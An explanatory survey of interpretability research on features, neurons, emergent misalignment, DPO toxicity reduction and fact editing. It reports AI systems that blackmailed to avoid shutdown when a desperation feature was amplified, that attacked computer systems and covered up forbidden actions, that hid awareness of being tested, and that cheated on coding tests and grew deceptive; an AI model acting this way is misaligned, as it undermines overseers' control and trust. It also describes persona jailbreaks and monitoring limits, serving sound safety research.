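They tested the method on ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, turning down only one of the features changed the answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, with different information each time. The score is (rank − 1)/(number of features − 1), where rank is the position Claude gave the correct feature, so 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5.

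| Information about each feature | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Text that activates it most strongly | 0.457 |
| Activating text and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating text and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using activating text alone was barely better than guessing, partly because the researchers deliberately chose features whose activating text and promoted tokens looked similar. The test shows that connections can help when the usual descriptions fail, but not that those descriptions are useless in general.

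The improvement is also modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.4, compared with 3 for guessing. Each score is an average over only ten groups. If each group had four features and the ranking were random, that average would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12, so even the best score is only slightly more than one standard error from chance. The comparison between rows is somewhat more reliable because all four rows used the same groups. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

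The researchers also applied the method to a disposition. They tested several features related to desperation in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and declines. Only one feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it, and only that feature led the model to blackmail when they turned it up. This is a single case, but it illustrates why a feature's label may not reveal whether it represents a topic or a disposition.

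### Anthropic's priorities by December 2026

Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders in 2026. The June issue of *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour but describes how unwieldy they are. An autoencoder produces a separate set of features for every token, and many of these concern grammar or exact wording. With 300 active features per token, a 500-token answer would give 150,000 activations to sort through.

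One method averaged the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and trained the autoencoder on the averages. A judge model preferred the resulting features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy compared with 95% for ordinary features, probably because averaging loses specific words and phrases.

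On December 3, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This had proved difficult, and the team now gives more priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour and finding out why it happened.

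Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators may learn less from reading what they write.

Some newer tools don't require a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Because the description covers the whole vector, the method can work even if a concept has no neuron or feature to itself. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards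 accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods. Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text as a basis for monitoring its deployed models, though Lindsey thinks the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

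## Toxic language and malicious personas

Anthropic's researchers mostly started with a feature and observed its effect on Claude. Researchers can also start with a model whose character changed in training and look for what changed inside it. Two groups did this for malicious behavior and toxic language, and their results seem to conflict. OpenAI researchers found a single feature that strongly controlled whether GPT-4o behaved maliciously. A team from Oxford and other universities studied models that had learned to use less toxic language, and found that the neurons most closely tied to toxic language explained little of the improvement. About half of all the neurons in each model had each contributed a little.

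### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

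Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other everyday subjects. They tested the retrained models on 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned if the answer showed an intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts.

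### Comparing the model before and after training

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version. They ran the original model and nine misaligned fine-tuned models on the same questions, then calculated how much each feature's average activation had increased in each fine-tuned model. They averaged these increases across the nine models and ranked the features by the result.

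A large increase doesn't show that a feature causes anything, so the researchers tested the top 1,000 by turning each one up in the original GPT-4o. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment, tuned the strength for each, and ended up with ten. The most powerful of these, which they named "toxic persona", was only tenth in the original ranking, and another was 573rd. The ranking cut two million candidates to a number they could test, but it was a poor guide to which features would matter most.

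Picking the best of 1,000 features also favours features that score well by chance, especially since the researchers used the same 44 questions to choose and score them. But when the researchers turned down the ten features in the misaligned models, misalignment fell, which would be unlikely if chance explained most of the first result.

### Turning the toxic persona up and down

Turning up the toxic persona feature made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of what Wang and colleagues call a comically evil character. Turning the feature down suppressed misalignment in models that had learned it from different kinds of bad data.

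The first result is good evidence that the feature is sufficient for the disposition. The second is weaker evidence that it is necessary, because the researchers subtracted a multiple of the feature's direction at every token instead of switching the feature off. If the feature's activation is 3 and they subtract 10, its net contribution to the stream is −7, whereas switching it off would make it 0. A push that strong might also suppress misalignment that the feature did not cause.

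Wang and colleagues dealt with incoherent text in two ways. The judge first set aside refusals and answers that were incoherent, off topic or absurd, and rated only the rest for malice. For each feature, the researchers also used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This rule is better than the cumulative count in the suicide experiment because it gives every feature one strength, chosen without regard to how misaligned the answers are.

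The judge's instructions define a category for satirical answers but exclude anything harmful from it, even if the model seems to be joking. A model that gives harmful answers while playing a villain is therefore classed as misaligned. That is reasonable for measuring risk, since bad advice can hurt someone whatever the tone, but the classification doesn't show whether the feature represents malice or playing a part.

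Wang and colleagues think the feature represents a type of character. In ordinary text, it fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable people. In chatbot conversations, it fires on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), particularly those that ask the chatbot to take on a persona. It distinguished persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a ROC AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with a ROC AUC of 0.93.

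The feature was also a good warning sign of misalignment. Its increase distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the tests did not detect misalignment until the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

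The toxic persona feature can fail as a warning sign, though. It was barely active in some models fine-tuned on human-written text, even though they gave misaligned answers and many incoherent ones. Wang and colleagues think this was a different phenomenon. If they are right, a developer who monitored only this feature would miss this kind of misalignment.

### Nine other features

Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction. Their labels include sarcastic advice, satire, understatement, scathing reviews and conflict in fan fiction. Several of the sarcasm features point in similar directions, but they are not duplicates.

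The features also have different effects. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while turning up the satire feature introduced factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of bad behaviours, and none matched the effect of any single feature. So the toxic persona feature had the strongest effect, but it doesn't account for everything that went wrong in the fine-tuned models.

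### Why bad car advice might produce a villain

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens the malicious characters because they make that advice more probable.

A hypothetical calculation shows why training on bad advice about one subject could affect a model's advice about many others. Suppose a model uses its training examples to infer who is writing. At first it assigns a probability of 99.9% to a helpful expert, 0.1% to a villain who gives bad advice about everything, and one in a million to an expert who is helpful except about cars. The helpful expert gives bad car advice 1% of the time, and the other two give it 90% of the time. After two examples of bad car advice, the villain's probability rises to about 89%, so the model now predicts bad advice about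 everything. The expert who is bad only with cars explains the examples equally well, but remains a thousand times less likely than the villain because it started that way.

Fine-tuning makes many small changes to the weights and may not do anything like this calculation. But Wang and colleagues have some direct evidence for their explanation. They turned up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted each training set. The model's predictions improved on all the sets of incorrect advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. Since training lowers prediction error, training on incorrect advice should tend to make this feature more active, even when no one intends to produce a malicious persona.

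Nadaf contrasts this type of explanation with one that involves no idea of a character, in which the weight changes that help with a narrow task also affect unrelated behaviour by accident.

Further training on good examples quickly reversed most of the damage. A model that had become misaligned from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after training on 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. However, the toxic persona feature then stayed above its original level, and the model remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, which suggests that the health training suppressed the misalignment rather than removing it.

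### Replications on open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments on four open models. It improved on the original ranking by comparing each misaligned model with a model fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject. A feature that becomes more active just because the model was trained on a lot of medical text will do so in both models, so the comparison filters it out.

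They picked 126 candidate features whose descriptions suggested something relevant, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or mockery. About 20% of these caused misalignment when turned up. The table shows the highest rates of misaligned answers, with no more than 10% of answers incoherent for the steered models:

| Model | After harmful fine-tuning | One feature turned up | Features with an effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
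| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% | 5 of 25 |

The fine-tuning figures are the highest in Vetter and colleagues' full results. Their summary gives lower fine-tuning figures for Llama (22.9%) and Qwen (24.6%), and the lower Llama figure makes the Llama feature appear to outperform fine-tuning when it did not.

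The steering rates are probably somewhat inflated, because Vetter and colleagues chose the steering strength that gave the most misalignment within the coherence limit and used only eight questions, with 30 answers to each. Wang and colleagues chose each strength by coherence alone.

However, as a control, they also steered each model with 50 random features from the same pool of features that had shifted most. A random feature's best rate averaged between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for a chosen feature. These figures exclude Gemma 3 27B, which had the most striking result. For the other three models, they rule out the idea that steering with any feature that changed in training will make a model malicious. They also show that the typical chosen feature had very little effect and that a few accounted for most of the effect.

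Vetter and colleagues then tried to repair the misaligned models. In Gemma 2, turning down a feature for megalomaniacal declarations brought misalignment close to 1% in all three fine-tuning subjects. But turning down the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to remove it across subjects, so those features were sufficient to cause misalignment but not necessary for it.

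Turning up features that the harmful training had weakened worked about as well. In Llama, turning up a feature for statements about being an assistant cut misaligned answers after medical fine-tuning from 22.9% to 1.7%. This feature presumably strengthens a competing character rather than containing the malice itself. That supports the worry that successfully steering a model away from misalignment may be weak evidence of where the misalignment came from.

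The same study also found that features causing misalignment fired strongly on web pages about villains and domination, but fine-tuning on such pages did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material had a clearer effect, so learning about villains seems to differ from learning to answer users like one.

Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model suggest that the persona takes up several directions rather than one. The model read identical answers after introductions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, so the difference in activations had to come from the introductions. For each of four unrelated subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

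Removing the shared directions from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These experiments tested both necessity and sufficiency on the same target, with controls for each, which is rare.

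But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the intervention was not specific. The model may have stayed aligned partly because it learned so little from the harmful examples. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast Betley and colleagues found between insecure code and an educational version of the same code. Training on the insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version.

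*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is more brittle than earlier work implied. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect depended on the lengths of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. They also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. The effect of response length is a reason for caution about the quick realignment of GPT-4o, but it doesn't explain the steering results, because turning up a feature requires no training data.

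### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

The work on toxic language began with a simpler picture. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues studied GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, before and after training to make it less toxic. The method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of continuations for the same prompt, one preferred to the other. For each continuation, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original model. With β as a constant, the loss is

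loss = −ln σ(β(r₊ − r₋)),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At the start of training, both values of r are zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the difference r₊ − r₋ becomes ln 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to −ln 0.8, or 0.22.

Lee and colleagues found neurons with output vectors that promote swear words and other toxic language. They argued that DPO works mainly by making a few of these neurons less active. On this account, toxicity is quite localised, and the trained model still has these neurons but has learned to avoid activating them.

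In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. The team included Andrew Lee, the first author of the earlier paper. They trained a probe to tell toxic comments from harmless ones, which gave them a toxic direction in each model's residual stream. They then selected the 256 neurons whose output vectors were closest to this direction. They based this selection only on what each neuron adds to the stream, whereas the neurons in the suicide experiment were chosen by what made them fire.

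Next, they took each model from before DPO and set those 256 neurons to their average activations after DPO, changing nothing else. This reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect. In GPT-2 Medium, the average toxicity score from an automatic classifier fell from 0.545 to 0.465, compared with 0.210 after DPO. The neurons therefore accounted for 24% of the reduction in that model, and for between 2.5% and 16.5% in the others. If DPO worked by quietening toxic neurons, they should have accounted for nearly all of it.

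Counting only neurons that visibly promote toxic words lowered the estimate further, to between 0.4% and 20%. Related papers also attribute less than half of the reduction to deactivating toxic neurons. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* gives a figure of 31.8%, and *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO* gives 4.9%, based on projections onto a toxicity probe.

The toxic neurons still contribute disproportionately to the reduction. In Llama, 256 neurons are about 0.06% of the total but account for 3.1% of the reduction, more than 50 times their proportional share. Across the four models, this ratio ranges from roughly 20 to 300. Lee and colleagues found neurons that matter more than most, but too few to explain the reduction.

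### How the rest is spread

DPO changed activations slightly across the whole network. The average shift for most neurons ranged from 0.66% in Llama to 16.7% in Mistral. A neuron can make the stream less toxic in four ways, depending on whether its output vector points toward or away from the toxic direction and whether its activation is positive or negative. In this invented example, each output vector has a component of 1 or −1 along the toxic direction:

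| Component of output vector | Activation before | Activation after | Contribution to toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Falls from 0.5 to 0.4 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Falls from −0.1 to −0.2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Falls from −0.5 to −0.6 |
| −1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Falls from 0.2 to 0.1 |

Lee and colleagues' explanation covers only the group in the first row. In Llama, the four groups are almost equal in size, so the explanation leaves out about three-quarters of the neurons that helped.

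In each model, DPO moved 52% to 58% of neurons in the direction that reduces toxicity and the rest in the opposite direction, so their effects partly cancelled. When Yang and colleagues set only the first group to their post-DPO activations, the drop in toxicity was 85% to 121% as large as DPO's. The drop could exceed DPO's because this intervention left out the neurons that DPO had moved in the wrong direction.

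They also reduced toxicity without DPO by slightly adjusting a little over half of the neurons. They chose the direction of each adjustment from the neuron's output vector and the sign of its activation. This matched or beat DPO's toxicity scores in all four models, although the resulting text overlapped slightly less with the reference sentences they used to check quality.

Yang and colleagues infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful abilities, and that small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. The first inference is plausible, given how little DPO changes. They did not test the claim about small disruptions, and it doesn't obviously follow. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little, disturbing a few at random should usually have little effect. A disturbance that pushes many of them the same way would be much more dangerous.

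### One direction, many neurons

The toxicity classifier scores offensive language, while OpenAI used a judge to detect malicious intent, which a model can express politely. Yang and colleagues explained how training removes a behaviour, and Wang and colleagues looked at how training adds one. These differences make it less likely that the two lines of work directly contradict each other, even though their conclusions differ.

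The best evidence that the results are compatible comes from a baseline in Yang and colleagues' own experiments. Besides changing neurons, they subtracted the toxic direction from the residual stream at the last layer. The table compares the results as a percentage of the reduction from DPO:

| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All helpful neurons | Subtracting one direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
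| GPT-2 Medium | 23.9% | 121% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.1% | 85% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 117% | 50% |

One direction had at least half the effect of DPO in every model, and far more than the 256 neurons that match it best. So the same behaviour in one model can look concentrated or spread out, depending on whether researchers count directions or neurons.

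This is possible because the stream is a sum. Suppose 10,000 neurons each change their contribution by a vector of length 0.01, of which only 0.001 lies along the toxic direction. The changes along that direction add up to 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. If the other parts of the changes are unrelated to each other, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a length of only about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. The total change is almost exactly a vector of length 10 in the toxic direction, even though each neuron's change was small and mostly in other directions. A researcher who adds a vector of length 10 in the toxic direction has nearly the same effect on the stream in a single step.

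A feature from an SAE trained on the residual stream can summarise many neurons in this way. The autoencoder behind the toxic persona feature takes its input from the middle of GPT-4o, after all the neurons and attention heads in the earlier layers have added to the stream. Finding this feature therefore shows that their contributions, however many there are, add up to a direction that later layers respond to, but it doesn't show that a small part of the network produces the persona.

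Wang and colleagues did not test whether the toxic persona has thousands of small contributors. One could test this by splitting the change along a direction into the parts that come from each component. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) does this for attention heads. It estimates a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model, then puts the output of one fine-tuned head at a time into the original model to measure that head's contribution.

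Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base version. Their test cases included models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and models that had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pretraining. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

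The toxicity results agree with this. After DPO, the neurons' output vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, so they still wrote in almost exactly the same directions, but by different amounts. Wang and colleagues could likewise describe what changed in the fine-tuned models using an autoencoder trained only on the base model. In all three cases, training seems to have adjusted the strength of existing parts more than it created new ones, though these adjustments could involve anything from a few neurons to half the network.

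A monitor that measures a direction in the residual stream can detect the combined effect of many small changes, which a monitor limited to the 256 most toxic neurons would mostly miss. Switching off those neurons would be a weak defence for the same reason. Someone with access to the model's internals can get the same effect more easily by making one large change instead of thousands of small ones.

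A single direction still simplifies what the model does. In GPT-2 Medium, Yang and colleagues split the toxic neurons' output vectors into three main directions, each linked to different toxic words. Most neurons did not align consistently with all three, and the same neuron could promote toxicity along one direction and reduce it along another. An average toxicity score can't show this, since a model that became less abusive but slightly more obscene might still score better overall.

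## Facts, and whether one neuron carries one concept

DPO made models less toxic by slightly changing about half of their neurons. A fact seems more likely to have a single location, because a model either completes "The capital of Ireland is" with "Dublin" or it doesn't. A developer who wants the model to forget a dangerous fact would like to know which part to remove, and researchers have been looking for such parts since at least 2021. In late 2026 the debate widened to whether a typical neuron has one identifiable function.

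### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used the term "knowledge neurons" for neurons that express a particular fact. They studied BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right, in a version with 36,864 neurons. They collected 27,738 facts from 34 relations, such as "place of birth", with about nine phrasings per relation on average.

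To score a neuron, they raised its activation gradually from 0 to its normal value a, and added up the gradient of P, the probability of the correct answer:

score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

Since only one activation changes, the score equals P(a) − P(0), or how much the answer's probability falls when the neuron is turned off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.80 with the neuron on and 0.72 with it off, the score is 0.08.

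For each phrasing, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose scores were more than a fifth of the highest score. They then discarded neurons that were kept for too few phrasings, because those might respond to wording or grammar. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. This is weak evidence that facts are concentrated in a few neurons, because they adjusted the required share of phrasings for each relation until the average was between two and five. A fact spread over hundreds of neurons could also have been left with about four.

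On average, two facts from the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts from different relations.

Turning off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Neurons chosen only because they were highly active had almost no effect, another case in which neurons responded to something without controlling it. The score used to select knowledge neurons already measures the effect of turning them off, so some of the 29% drop is expected and doubling is a fairer test. A 29% drop also may not change the answer, since "Dublin" would still be the most likely answer if its probability fell from 0.80 to 0.57.

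Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by changing the output vectors of about four neurons. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each and added a larger multiple of the new one's. The new answer became the top prediction 34.4% of the time, but never when they edited random neurons instead. However, this edit would work on any neuron that fires strongly on the prompt, even one unrelated to the old answer. Most random neurons are probably too inactive on a given prompt for the edit to matter.

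In a test closer to unlearning, setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero to erase the whole place-of-birth relation raised BERT's perplexity on that relation from 1,450 to 2,996, but raised its perplexity on other relations by only 1.1%. The effect was quite specific, but BERT hardly knew these facts to begin with. If the perplexity covers only the missing word, 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 1,450 for the right answer. BERT knew people's citizenship much better, with a perplexity of 28. Erasing that relation raised the perplexity only to 38, so by the same calculation the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%.

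### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

Later methods changed facts far more reliably. The best known is ROME, which Meng and colleagues published in 2022. It edits the weights of a single feed-forward layer, which they chose with a technique called causal tracing.

In causal tracing, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" with random noise added to the subject. In one example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of the lost probability returns. If the probability rises to 0.462, half of the loss has been recovered, so the tracing effect at that place is 0.5. A large effect suggests that information about the fact passes through that place.

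If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where tracing shows large effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could recall. For each fact, they used ROME to install a false answer in one of nine layers and compared the edit's success with the tracing effect in the same layer.

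The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful on facts with larger tracing effects (correlation −0.13).

That experiment left little variation for tracing to explain, because the average success rate was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues then repeated it with three other editing methods and with other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Over all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

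An edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because every layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the score of "Seattle", and layer 15 normally adds nothing relevant. If someone edits layer 15 so that it adds 10 to the score of "Rome" whenever the prompt is about the Space Needle, the model will answer "Rome" because its score is higher, even though the original fact is still stored in layer 5. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

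In their view, causal tracing does show where a model carries information about a fact, but that is a different question from where to intervene. The experiments covered whole layers, short English prompts and two fairly small models, so neurons in larger models might behave differently. But the result undermines a common way of validating a location, which is to edit it and take success as confirmation. Unless researchers also try editing other places, they can't tell whether the location mattered.

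### Neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search for knowledge neurons to grammar instead of facts, looking for the neurons that make BERT choose "those horses" over "that horses". They found one neuron for singular words such as "this" and another for plural words such as "these". The search located grammar about as precisely as it had located facts.

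Turning off the plural neuron made words such as "several" and "both" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the rule of grammar.

Turning off these neurons also rarely changed BERT's choice. The largest effect was a drop in accuracy from 100% to 94.8% on one test. The same editing method had done badly on facts in an earlier evaluation by Yao and colleagues, with success rates from 1.66% to 47.86% depending on the model and dataset.

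ROME changes the answer almost every time, so Niu and colleagues looked at what else changed. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. The edits changed how the model completed particular phrases, but not what it said when the same matter was phrased differently.

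From this, Niu and colleagues argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The failure on "tooth pain" is good evidence for their view, but the failure to reverse the sentence about Canada is weaker evidence, because a model might store "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" separately. The fact would then have more than one location, and an editor could find the right place for one direction and leave the other intact. A developer who removed a dangerous fact this way might leave it available in the other direction.

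### Goodfire's case for clean neurons

These disputes concern whether a few neurons store a fact. Interpretability researchers had meanwhile mostly stopped studying single neurons, because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues in two publications that they were wrong to stop.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

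Poles exist because of how recent models compute activations. Each neuron has two sets of input weights, which produce two numbers, g and u:

activation = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ) × u

The part that depends on g acts as a gate. It is close to zero when g is very negative and close to g when g is large. With g = 4 and u = 2, the activation is about 7.9. Changing u to −2 makes it about −7.9, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. A neuron with unrelated functions on the two sides would therefore count as two clean poles, so the figure for whole neurons could be lower than 90%.

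Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the improvement to newer models and better tools. But the studies also used different criteria, so the figures don't show how much of the difference comes from the networks themselves.

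Cammarata also offers an explanation other than superposition for neurons that still look mixed. He thinks most of them start with one concept and expand to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later fired on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its triggers were unrelated.

The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single concept. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether these are one concept or three is partly a matter of taste.

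*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper, provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, or experts. In each layer, the researchers kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. With a starting loss of 2.00, for example, that increase would raise perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8.

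That is a small effect for removing so much activity, but it doesn't show that each neuron represents only one concept. The set of 320 neurons changes from token to token, and a neuron that fires rarely can still fire for several unrelated reasons. Superposition works best when concepts are rare, so it also predicts that most neurons will be nearly inactive most of the time.

Evidence about what the neurons do is more relevant. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network activate a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped its firings into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all their influence. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

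AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, which a judge model used to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a description can pass even if it is too broad. For example, "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron fired only on passages about Colorado's mountains.

A harder test switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with values that the judge predicted token by token. Where the neuron was strongly active, this repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could have repaired. So the descriptions capture much, but not all, of what the neurons contribute, and they work best when the neurons fire strongly.

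testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts these results rest on. The post, a reply on the forum LessWrong, lists inputs that might be harder to explain, such as gibberish, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks matter most for harmful content. A description that holds on ordinary web pages is of limited use to a monitor if it fails on prompts that someone designed to mislead the model.

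### A smaller share of a larger number

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the test measured how many neurons had to stay on at each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number that had to stay on rose about 20-fold. The same happened to a lesser extent in the other three families of ordinary models, those without experts:

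| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Some of the increase may come from how the test limits the rise in loss. The limit is 2.9% of the model's original loss, which is usually lower in larger models. A model with a loss of 3.0 is allowed a rise of 0.087, while one with a loss of 2.0 is allowed only 0.058. Larger models therefore usually have to meet a stricter standard, which presumably takes more neurons. This is unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase, though.

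Both trends can be true. The falling share means that a larger model uses its neurons more selectively, but because the number rises, someone who wanted to explain everything that affects one token would have more neurons to read about. At 286,000 neurons, nobody could do that by hand, even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description.

inneratom-ai also points out that Goodfire's 320 neurons leave out the shared expert, a sub-network that processes every token and that Goodfire left untouched. With its neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all of them together brought the share needed down to 12%.

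Neurons in experts may look more selective than they are because the router limits which tokens they receive. If an expert receives only tokens about the weather, a neuron in it that fires on "cold" will never receive "cold" meaning the illness. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This result may not apply to the Qwen model that Goodfire studied, because no one has run the check on it and its router depends much less on which token it is handling.

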